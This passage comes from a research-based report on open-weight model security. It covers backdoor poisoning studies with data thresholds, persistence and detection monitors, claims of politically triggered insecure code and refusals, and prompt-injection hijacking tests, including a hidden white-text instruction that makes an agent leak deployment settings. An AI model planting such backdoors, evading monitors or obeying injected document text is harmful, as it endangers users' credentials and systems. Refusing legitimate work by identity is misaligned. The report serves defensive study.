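Benchmark scores didn't reveal the poisoning either. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored within about half a point of the original on average. The smaller model lost about six points, but the same model fine-tuned without poisoned data lost seven, so the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison.

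#### The number of poisoned examples

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. The researchers conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for simpler behaviors. The data fit this conclusion, though perhaps less neatly than the researchers suggest, because the success rate also rose with the share. It went from 0 of 18 runs when under 15% of the data was poisoned to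 4 of 4 runs above 65%, with one dip in between. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because adding poisoned examples to a fixed clean set increases both their number and their share. The best evidence that the number matters is that small sets of poisoned examples failed at every share.

The threshold of 750 examples is specific to this setup, since BadAgent needed no more than 500. Near the threshold, the outcome also depended heavily on chance. Four runs on identical data ended with almost the same training error, but their backdoors fired on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests. Someone who unknowingly trained on poisoned data could not have told from the training error whether the model had learned the backdoor.

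The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely, and many fired on most ordinary requests, which a user would soon notice. An attacker therefore needs about a thousand poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones, which is a small dataset for fine-tuning.

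### Four attempts to catch it

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to detect their own backdoor in four ways, which differ mostly in what a defender needs.

| Method | Who could run it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each tool call before it runs | Anyone running the agent | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling the model at high randomness | Anyone with the weights | The malicious call appeared in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, and never with the clean twins |
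| Comparing how far training moved the weights | Model hubs and safety teams | Poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean twins' |
| Alignment benchmarks | Model hubs and safety teams | No reliable difference |

The runtime monitor has two stages. First, a small classifier rates each tool call as safe, suspicious or critical in a few milliseconds. By itself, it caught every malicious call but also rated 16% of legitimate calls as critical, which would make the agent very annoying to use. A second, larger language model therefore reads the conversation behind each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%, which would still mean eight or nine false alarms a day for an agent that makes 500 calls. The two stages together took about half a second per call on average.

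The choice of the second model matters. The closed model gpt-5-nano had a false-positive rate of 0.67% but was about four times slower. A very small open model let through two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations, the user had been asking about credentials for the storage service that the attack used, and the small model mistook the upload for part of the user's task.

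The 100% detection rate is limited evidence because all 3,181 malicious calls in the test contained the same upload command. The classifier had never seen this command in training, which is encouraging, but the result shows only that it can catch one fairly blatant command in many different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and give no margin of error for the figure. An attacker who disguised the theft as routine work would presumably be harder to detect.

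**Sampling at high randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks less probable words. At very high temperatures, the poisoned models sometimes made the malicious call even with an earlier date. The rate was 2.1% to 4.1% at the highest setting, while the clean twins never made the call in 12,000 attempts. Of the four methods, this is the most attractive for somebody in the firm's position because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

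But the researchers found the malicious call by searching for text they had written themselves. The firm would have to recognize it among thousands of commands from an erratic model. The runtime monitor could screen the commands first. If its false-positive rate were no worse at high temperatures, a test of 3,000 requests would give about 50 false alarms and between 60 and 120 real ones, and a person reading them would probably notice the same unexplained upload recurring. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using the classifier this way but have not tried it on other attacks. The extra reinforcement learning also made the leaks somewhat rarer, so an attacker could probably reduce them further.

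**Comparing the weights.** All fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, so a change alone isn't suspicious. The model has to be compared with a clean one trained in the same way on the same data, without the poison. Pallakonda and colleagues had such a model. A hub would have to train one from the uploader's description of the training, which a malicious uploader could falsify. The researchers did not test how inaccurate the description could be before the method fails. The firm can't use the method because it doesn't know how the stranger trained the model, and because compression to four bits has changed nearly every weight.

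**Alignment benchmarks.** These tests measure traits such as truthfulness and social bias. The researchers hoped that poisoning a model might damage its general good behavior and so affect its scores. On the truthfulness test, the poisoned version of the larger model and its clean twin scored 0.3 points apart. On a test of whether models refuse the right requests, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. The only large gap was on one bias test, and only for the larger model. It could easily have been chance, because there was only one clean twin to compare against. None of the test questions contained the trigger, so the tests measured behavior that the attack had left unchanged.

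These results come from one model family in two small sizes, with one trigger and one malicious command. A date is an unusually easy trigger to test for. The firm could set the date in the agent's instructions a few years ahead, let it work in an isolated environment, and check which commands it runs. That would have exposed SilentCall in minutes, but the training method would work just as well with a customer's name, a region or a topic, and nobody can test every possible trigger. The researchers also warn that whoever makes a compressed copy of a model could add a backdoor while compressing it.

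### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many companies train a downloaded model further before they use it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. This training changes the weights, so it might remove a backdoor by accident, even though the trigger never appears in the company's examples and nothing in them directly teaches the model to ignore it.

In an early attempt to remove the backdoors, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their BadAgent models on clean data, but the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The attempt was fairly weak because the clean dataset was smaller than the poisoned one.

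In a more realistic test, described in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when it read a trigger comment in code. Then, as an unsuspecting company might, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples of successful software work, and afterward used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving programming tasks.

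They also tested a second version of the backdoor, which they had trained, without access to the company's data, to survive such treatment.

| Attack success rate | 3 billion | 7 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, before further training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Backdoor built to last, after fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
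| After reinforcement learning | 22% | 76% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning did not reduce what remained. In a variant of the test where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, although with only 100 test cases this might be noise. Further fine-tuning on the same examples weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

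A 7% success rate is still a serious problem for an agent with deployment credentials. An attacker who can put the trigger in a code library gets a new chance every time the agent reads that code. If the chances were independent, the backdoor would work at least once in ten readings about half the time. The low rate would also make the backdoor harder to find, because even a tester who tried the right trigger would usually see nothing wrong.

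After Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor, the 30-billion-parameter model solved only 20 of 300 benchmark tasks, down from 101. Anyone who compared the two versions would have rejected the altered one, so a benchmark can expose a poorly executed attack. SilentCall shows that attackers can avoid this loss of performance, at least on smaller models.

A company could also try to remove a backdoor on purpose. It can't train directly against a trigger it doesn't know, but Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method on Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond harmlessly to that trigger, hoping this will remove the unknown backdoor too. The triggers in the experiments included the user's location, network address and language, and the harmful acts included deleting files and transferring money.

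Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 15 experiments the original survived intact, and in 19 the original trigger set off the harmful act that the defender had planted. The unlearning step then removed most of the remaining backdoors. After it, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, and the models lost only a little of their ability to do ordinary tasks. When an attacker had planted several backdoors at once, the defender's backdoor erased them less often, in about 36% of cases, but unlearning still removed most of them.

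Huang and colleagues found that a model can stop the harmful act and still recognize the trigger. The evidence is clearest for the defender's own backdoor. In one version of the unlearning, they trained models to announce that they had seen the trigger, decline the harmful act and continue with the user's task. The models announced the trigger every time, and the harmful act almost disappeared. The evidence is thinner for the original, unknown backdoor. The researchers examined one treated model with a technique that translates its intermediate calculations into the words they make more likely. When the original trigger was present, words related to it still appeared in the middle of the calculation, but the model gave a normal answer.

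A model that detects a trigger and does nothing is much better than one that uploads the firm's credentials. But the firm could not confirm that the treatment had worked, because it would not know the original triggers. Huang and colleagues knew them, so they could measure their success. The firm would also have to retrain the model well, using a method that has been tested on only one type of agent, when it could download the base model from Alibaba and skip the stranger's fine-tune.

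### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, and none of these studies reports finding one in a model released by a malicious publisher. The fake Privacy Filter and the XZ compromise were real attacks, but neither relied on altered weights. Mithril Security altered PoisonGPT's weights, but only as a demonstration.

So nobody knows how common such models are. An absence of public reports would be weak evidence that they are rare, because a good backdoor produces no symptoms until somebody triggers it. If the firm's agent leaked credentials, the developers would probably suspect a hijacking or a careless mistake first, and they might delete the model without investigating further.

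There are also reasons to think few attackers have tried this. Stealing passwords with a script is easier than training a model, although training time wouldn't deter anybody, since SilentCall took half an hour. A backdoored fine-tune has to attract users who will give it tools and credentials, and most uploads attract hardly anyone. The attacker also leaves evidence in a public file that anyone can keep and examine for years. These reasons apply less to a patient attacker who wants access to one particular company, or to one who already runs a popular account.

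If the firm suspected a backdoor, its best chance of proving it would be to reproduce the event. It would need the exact model file and chat template, along with everything the agent had read before the harmful call, including the date in its instructions. With SilentCall, rerunning the same conversation would reproduce the upload almost every time, and changing one detail at a time would eventually identify the date as the trigger. The developers could then run the base model on the same conversation to see whether the behavior came from the fine-tune. An upload to a stranger's storage account would be strong evidence that somebody had planned it, because honest training data would be unlikely to contain that address. If the agent had only written a weak password check, the developers might reproduce it just as reliably and still not know whether anyone had intended it.

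## Worse code for some users, without proof of intent

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, may write less secure code when the prompt names a client the Chinese government dislikes. The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full downloadable model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or website could not have affected the answers.

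The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, the model read a sentence that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and only the ending varied. An ending could name a kind of client (a financial institution), a place or group (Taiwan, the Uyghurs), or both. None of these details was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 endings, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and by that comparison the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

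When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", which slightly overstates the relative increase of 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, so out of 100 programs for the Tibetan client, about 19 would have been flawed anyway and about eight more would be flawed because of the client.

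R1 also refused 45% of requests from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. Since CrowdStrike ran the bare model, this behavior must come from the weights.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The number 121 comes from CrowdStrike's list of endings, which has 108 combinations of 12 kinds of client and 9 places or groups, counting "none" in each, plus 13 named organizations. One of the 121 is the plain sentence, which leaves 120 endings to compare with it. Each ending got 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is exactly 68 answers.

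The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such percentages is

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 7.4 percentage points.

So the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. If this had been the only comparison, it would just about count as statistically significant. But an ending with no effect at all would still produce a rise this large about 1.5% of the time, and with 120 endings one should expect about two such rises by luck, along with about two equally large falls. (This treats all answers as independent. Because every ending was tested on the same 50 tasks, the margin for those tasks is probably a bit narrower, and the margin for programming in general is wider.)

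Part of the gap is also unrelated to Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post article on CrowdStrike's experiment, in which 22.8% of answers for industrial control systems contained flaws when the prompts named no place. If that figure comes from the same data, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 percentage points of the gap, with a margin of error of 7.6 points.

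Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it published a rate for this one very specific client but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or the rest of Tibet. That seems to me a fair criticism of the publication, but the data behind it might be much better than the example, since random variation wouldn't follow political lines.

If prompts mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong produced worse code for nearly every kind of client, chance would be a poor explanation. Each place or group has 12 × 250 = 3,000 answers, enough to measure a gap to within about two percentage points. CrowdStrike says that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet makes the code significantly less secure, and it may well be right. But it hasn't published the rates or explained whether it corrected for making so many comparisons, so outsiders can't check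 the claim.

The largest published gap is for the Islamic State. According to the Washington Post figures, 42.1% of R1's answers were unsafe when the group would be running the control system, about 19 points above the figure for control systems in general. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, R1 refused 61% of Islamic State requests, and the tasks it accepted may have been unusual. Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, so this result is weak evidence of anything specific to Beijing's politics.

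### An attempt to repeat the result

Researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect and reported the result on the forum LessWrong in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, running each task five times, and saw no noticeable difference.

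This test was too small to be strong evidence either way. It had 100 answers per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the difference. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of this size would detect a significant difference only about 28% of the time. With CrowdStrike's 250 answers per condition, the chance would be about 59%, and reaching 80% would take roughly 410.

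The test also had little room to show an effect, because the grader flagged 85% of the control answers as vulnerable and only the other 15 in 100 could get worse. In CrowdStrike's figures, the Tibetan client made about one in ten secure answers insecure. At that rate, only 1.5 more answers in 100 would become insecure, which is too few to notice. A commenter who read the control answers thought the code really was that insecure.

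The researchers' other tests are more informative. They ran the same comparison on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that uses a program rather than a language model to find flaws, and again saw no difference. If CrowdStrike's rates were correct, that test had roughly a 64% chance of detecting the gap. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when the prompts described the client in much more provocative terms. The researchers warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. Their results should lower confidence in a large, general effect, but they are compatible with a modest one.

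Anyone who repeats the test also needs the right copy of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from mostly Western models on China-sensitive questions, but that the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher than with a prompt that named no client. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%, while Claude's fell by 18%.

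Kimi K2.5, the fourth Chinese model, didn't change at all. Help Net Security points out in *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* that it also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. Booz Allen acknowledges that Kimi "performed best overall", yet concludes that Chinese models produce less secure code in general and recommends blocking them from government and critical infrastructure by default.

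Claude's 18% change is also hard to interpret. If it is within the range of chance, then so are the rises of 20% and 5%, and only Qwen3-Coder's result stands out. If it is real, then an American model's code also depends on who is asking, although Americans will object less to the direction of the change.

It's hard to tell which, because Booz Allen gives no margins of error or sample sizes for these percentages. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and dozens of conditions. The percentages are also relative, so a rise of 130% could mean going from one flaw per program to a little over two, or from 10 to 23.

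In some of the experiments, the descriptions of the user differed in more than nationality. The neutral description contained no security guidance, while the American one cited military security standards and mentioned pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Differences in a model's responses might therefore have been due to the guidance rather than the nationality. The account of refusals is also inconsistent. The appendix states that every Chinese vendor refused the China-related version of its sensitive tasks in all cases, but its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80% for the Chinese models.

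CrowdStrike sells security products, and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology work and promotes its testing tools in its report. These commercial interests are a reason to want the full data, though they don't make the measurements wrong. They may also have influenced the wording. Booz Allen's report says there is no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but the headline of its press release says that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which most readers would take to mean that the flaws were hidden on purpose.

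### Why a model might do this

DeepSeek could have deliberately trained R1 to write worse code for certain people, perhaps on government orders. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely, though a Republican congressman soon cited its study as evidence of the Chinese Communist Party's hostile intentions. Adding a flaw to one program out of twelve would be an odd way to sabotage code, because the attacker wouldn't know which programs had the flaw and few targets would mention Tibet in a prompt. SilentCall's planted backdoor, by comparison, fired almost every time with its trigger and almost never without it. But a small statistical effect is much easier to deny, so its weakness doesn't rule out sabotage.

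The worse code may be a side effect of censorship training. Chinese developers have to train their models to handle political subjects in approved ways. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that a provider must submit 2,000 test questions before a public launch, and that the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them while wrongly refusing no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Training a model to pass could teach it to associate certain names with something bad, and CrowdStrike suggests that this association then affects its code.

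CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. In the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes, models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give toxic answers to general questions. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not. The analogy is suggestive, but the experiment went from bad code to bad general behavior, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation goes from political training to bad code.

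Political training can spill over into other subjects. CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, asked four Chinese models about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers, even when the question was about somewhere like Australia. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did so much less often. Booz Allen's ranking was nearly the reverse, with Kimi's code unchanged and Qwen's much worse. The two studies tested different versions of Qwen, so the comparison is loose. Still, if censorship training makes code worse, the amount of propaganda in a model's answers is a bad guide to how much worse its code gets.

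**Uneven training data.** The Washington Post also raised the possibility that the code R1 learned from was worse for some regions. If public projects that mention Tibet tend to be written by less experienced programmers, a model could write worse code for Tibet by imitating them, without any political training.

Models are sensitive to wording in general. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a prompt can significantly change how often open models write insecure code. A difference in results between two prompts may therefore be noise rather than an effect of what the added words mean.

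*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such differences can mislead. The researchers had seven models write more than 30 million programs while playing people of different countries, occupations and genders. In 12 of 14 comparisons, the code seemed to vary most by country. But there were fewer programs per country than per occupation or gender, and smaller samples vary more by chance. The researchers shuffled the labels at random to estimate this chance variation, and once they accounted for it, the typical country effect disappeared. However, none of the seven models was Chinese, and the study did not measure security.

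Two smaller studies tested whether details about the user or industry change the code that models write. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the user's nationality, gender and experience. These details changed how often the code was correct by a few percentage points, but had no systematic effect on its security. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested prompts from eight industries, including defense and nuclear power, on models that included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. No industry differed significantly from the neutral prompt, but the samples were large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more, and R1 returned code for just 43% of prompts. Neither study used politically sensitive clients, so neither tested CrowdStrike's claim directly,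 but their results make it more plausible that CrowdStrike's finding was noise.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The easiest step would be for CrowdStrike to publish all 121 rates. A new experiment could then use a few endings chosen in advance, at least 400 answers for each, and controls such as "based in Bhutan". Bhutan is about as rare in programming as Tibet but much less sensitive in China. If the code for Bhutan were as bad as the code for Tibet, uneven data would be the better explanation. If the code were worse only for the sensitive names, the cause would probably be political in some way.

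Researchers could test whether censorship training is responsible by comparing models that had more and less of it. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and V3 censored far fewer. If censorship training causes the insecure code, V3 should have a smaller security gap than R1.

Researchers can also remove the censorship and measure again. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, identified a pattern in models' internal calculations that tracks political sensitivity. Deleting this pattern ended the censorship and produced accurate answers in most of the models tested, but one model made up historical events instead.

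The company Hirundo tried something similar with code. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. This gap and two others disappeared after Hirundo removed what it calls the model's "CCP alignment". The result is some of the better evidence that the weaker code is a side effect of that alignment, and Hirundo is the second company to find that Qwen3-Coder does worse for American clients. But if Hirundo picked those three gaps because they were the largest of many, they would probably have shrunk on a second measurement even if the model hadn't been changed. Hirundo also publishes the modified model and sells this kind of work. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found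 no independent replication by the start of November.

Even a perfect result of this kind would not exclude sabotage, because retraining that removes the censorship might also remove a deliberate weakness. The extra flaws would be hard to explain as a side effect if they were nearly always the same exploitable mistake, or if they were kinds that common scanners don't detect. Training data that paired sensitive clients with flawed code would be stronger evidence of sabotage, but developers rarely release their data.

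### Whether intent matters to the user

For a single program, it hardly matters whether a flaw is deliberate, because an attacker can exploit an accidental one just as easily. The firm should review and test the agent's code in either case. Most of the flaws in CrowdStrike's figures had nothing to do with the client, so switching to a model with a lower baseline rate of flaws could help more than avoiding sensitive words. The firm can also leave customers' names out of its prompts, although a coding agent will often find them in the files it reads.

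Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the worse code is an untargeted side effect of training, the firm can get a reasonable estimate of the effect by running its own tasks a few hundred times with and without the customer's name. A saboteur could make the code worse only under a condition the firm would never think to test, and could also make the next release worse after this one had passed the firm's tests.

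## Models that outsiders can easily hijack

An outsider can hijack an agent just by getting it to read some text, even if the model is exactly what an honest developer meant to release. Unlike sabotage, this doesn't require access to the model before the firm downloads it.

Suppose somebody posing as a customer sends the ten-person firm a document with the requirements for a new login page. A developer asks the agent to read it and make the changes. The sender has added a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling AI agents that the job includes copying the deployment settings into a public bug report.

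1. The agent calls a tool that extracts the document's text. The tool ignores colors, so the hidden paragraph comes out looking like the rest.
2. The chat template labels the document as tool output and puts it into the same text as the firm's standing instructions and the developer's request.
3. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it calls one tool to open the settings file and another to post the report. The harness runs both, since the agent may make calls of each kind.
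4. The agent builds the login page and tells the developer that it has finished.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, considers hijacking the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate instructions from data. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to step 2, because current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input.

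The labels in the chat template help only if the model has learned to follow them. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended order of priority as the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in outside material. But a model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A requirements document may say that a login page must lock after five failed attempts, and the programmer using the agent wants it to implement that. So the model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and a model's developer can train it to be excellent at programming without teaching it to judge this well.

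### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were still on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login credentials.

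TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The result therefore applies to the models that people download. But NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, and "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 72% against 6%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of country of origin from that of open weights, because it sets Chinese open-weight models against American frontier models that were mostly closed. The announcement gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss, the one American open-weight model in the evaluation.

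CAISI had a political assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate frontier models from China, and its other tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI. In the announcement of CAISI's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House has since become more closely involved with CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it in about April 2026. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

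This is a reason to check which models CAISI chose to compare and which results it put in the headline, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### GLM-5.2 and HijackEval

CAISI's next detailed hijacking result was much better for a Chinese developer, the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The assessment includes results from HijackEval, a private test in which an agent works in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents.

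CAISI collected 31 publicly available attacks. It combined four malicious tasks with three ways to deliver an attack to the agent (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each model and each of the 12 combinations, CAISI found which of the 31 attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. This imitates an attacker who tests the known attacks before using one.

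No public attack ever hijacked GLM-5.2. Since CAISI's mandate gave it little reason to flatter a Chinese model, I find this result fairly credible.

CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

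Some of the remaining gap may come from software around the models. CAISI tested the closed models with the safeguards their developers provide to the public, which can include separate filters, and tested the open-weight models without additions. The test fairly compares what the firm would get by renting a closed model or downloading an open-weight one, but it is less fair as a comparison of the models themselves.

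### Why attackers' persistence matters

An earlier CAISI experiment showed that testing an agent only against known attacks can understate how easily it is hijacked. In work published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, such as banking, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the firm's setup.

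Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must have been consistently hard to attack. The averages also don't show which harms are likely. One of the tasks that often succeeded was getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which is one of the worst harms for a coding agent with deployment credentials.

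Open weights make it easier to adapt an attack and to repeat it. An attacker can download the model the firm uses and try thousands of versions of a document on a private machine before sending one. Attempts against a closed model have to pass through the provider's servers, where somebody may notice them.

A public competition tested a much wider range of models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looked normal.

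Some attacks succeeded against every model. They worked in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. The competition's sponsors included AI companies, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so favoritism in the attacks is unlikely.

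After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on a strong model will therefore often work unchanged on a weak one.

### Comparing models within and between countries

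The easiest model to hijack in the competition was an American one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the Chinese models did better. Three tests from October and November 2026 also show large differences that nationality doesn't explain. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured attacks delivered through synthetic documents that models used to write compliance records. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studied attacks that tamper with the user's task, and *INFUSE* (2026) compared agents from several model families. The tests used different attacks, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

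| Test | Chinese models hijacked | Other models hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reused competition attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | Qwen3 VL 53%, Kimi K2 with reasoning 30% | Amazon Nova 1 Premier 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B 90% | Llama 3.1 8B 86%, Mistral 7B 84%, GPT-4o 56%, Claude Sonnet 5 11% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override*, no defense | DeepSeek V3.1 23%, Kimi K2.5 17%, GLM-5 13% | |
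| *INFUSE* | | GPT-5 26%, GPT-5.4 13%, GPT-5-Nano 8% |

The firm would have gained almost nothing by rejecting Qwen2.5-7B for being Chinese and choosing the American Llama or the French Mistral instead. Claude would have been a big improvement, but nobody can download its weights. The American lead comes mostly from a few closed models, chiefly Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the competition, open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than closed ones, and they included Meta's SecAlign, an American model trained specifically to resist these attacks.

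Resistance can also change quickly within one company. Reused attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro about a third as often as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But newer or larger models aren't reliably safer. GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in *INFUSE*. However, GPT-5 was one of the American models in CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek, and the GPT family did well in the competition.

The Chinese models lagged behind the best American ones wherever researchers tested both, so the country would be a reasonable clue if the firm knew nothing else about two models. But the firm can find out much more by testing them, and changing the agent's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. One common defense, the "sandwich", repeats the user's request after the outside material. It cut the success rate of attacks against Kimi K2.5 from 17% to 10%, below GLM-5's rate without a defense,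 and the agent didn't get worse at its ordinary tasks.

### Newer models and less obvious attacks

There is less evidence on how easily outsiders can hijack the newest open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only how well the model could attack other systems.

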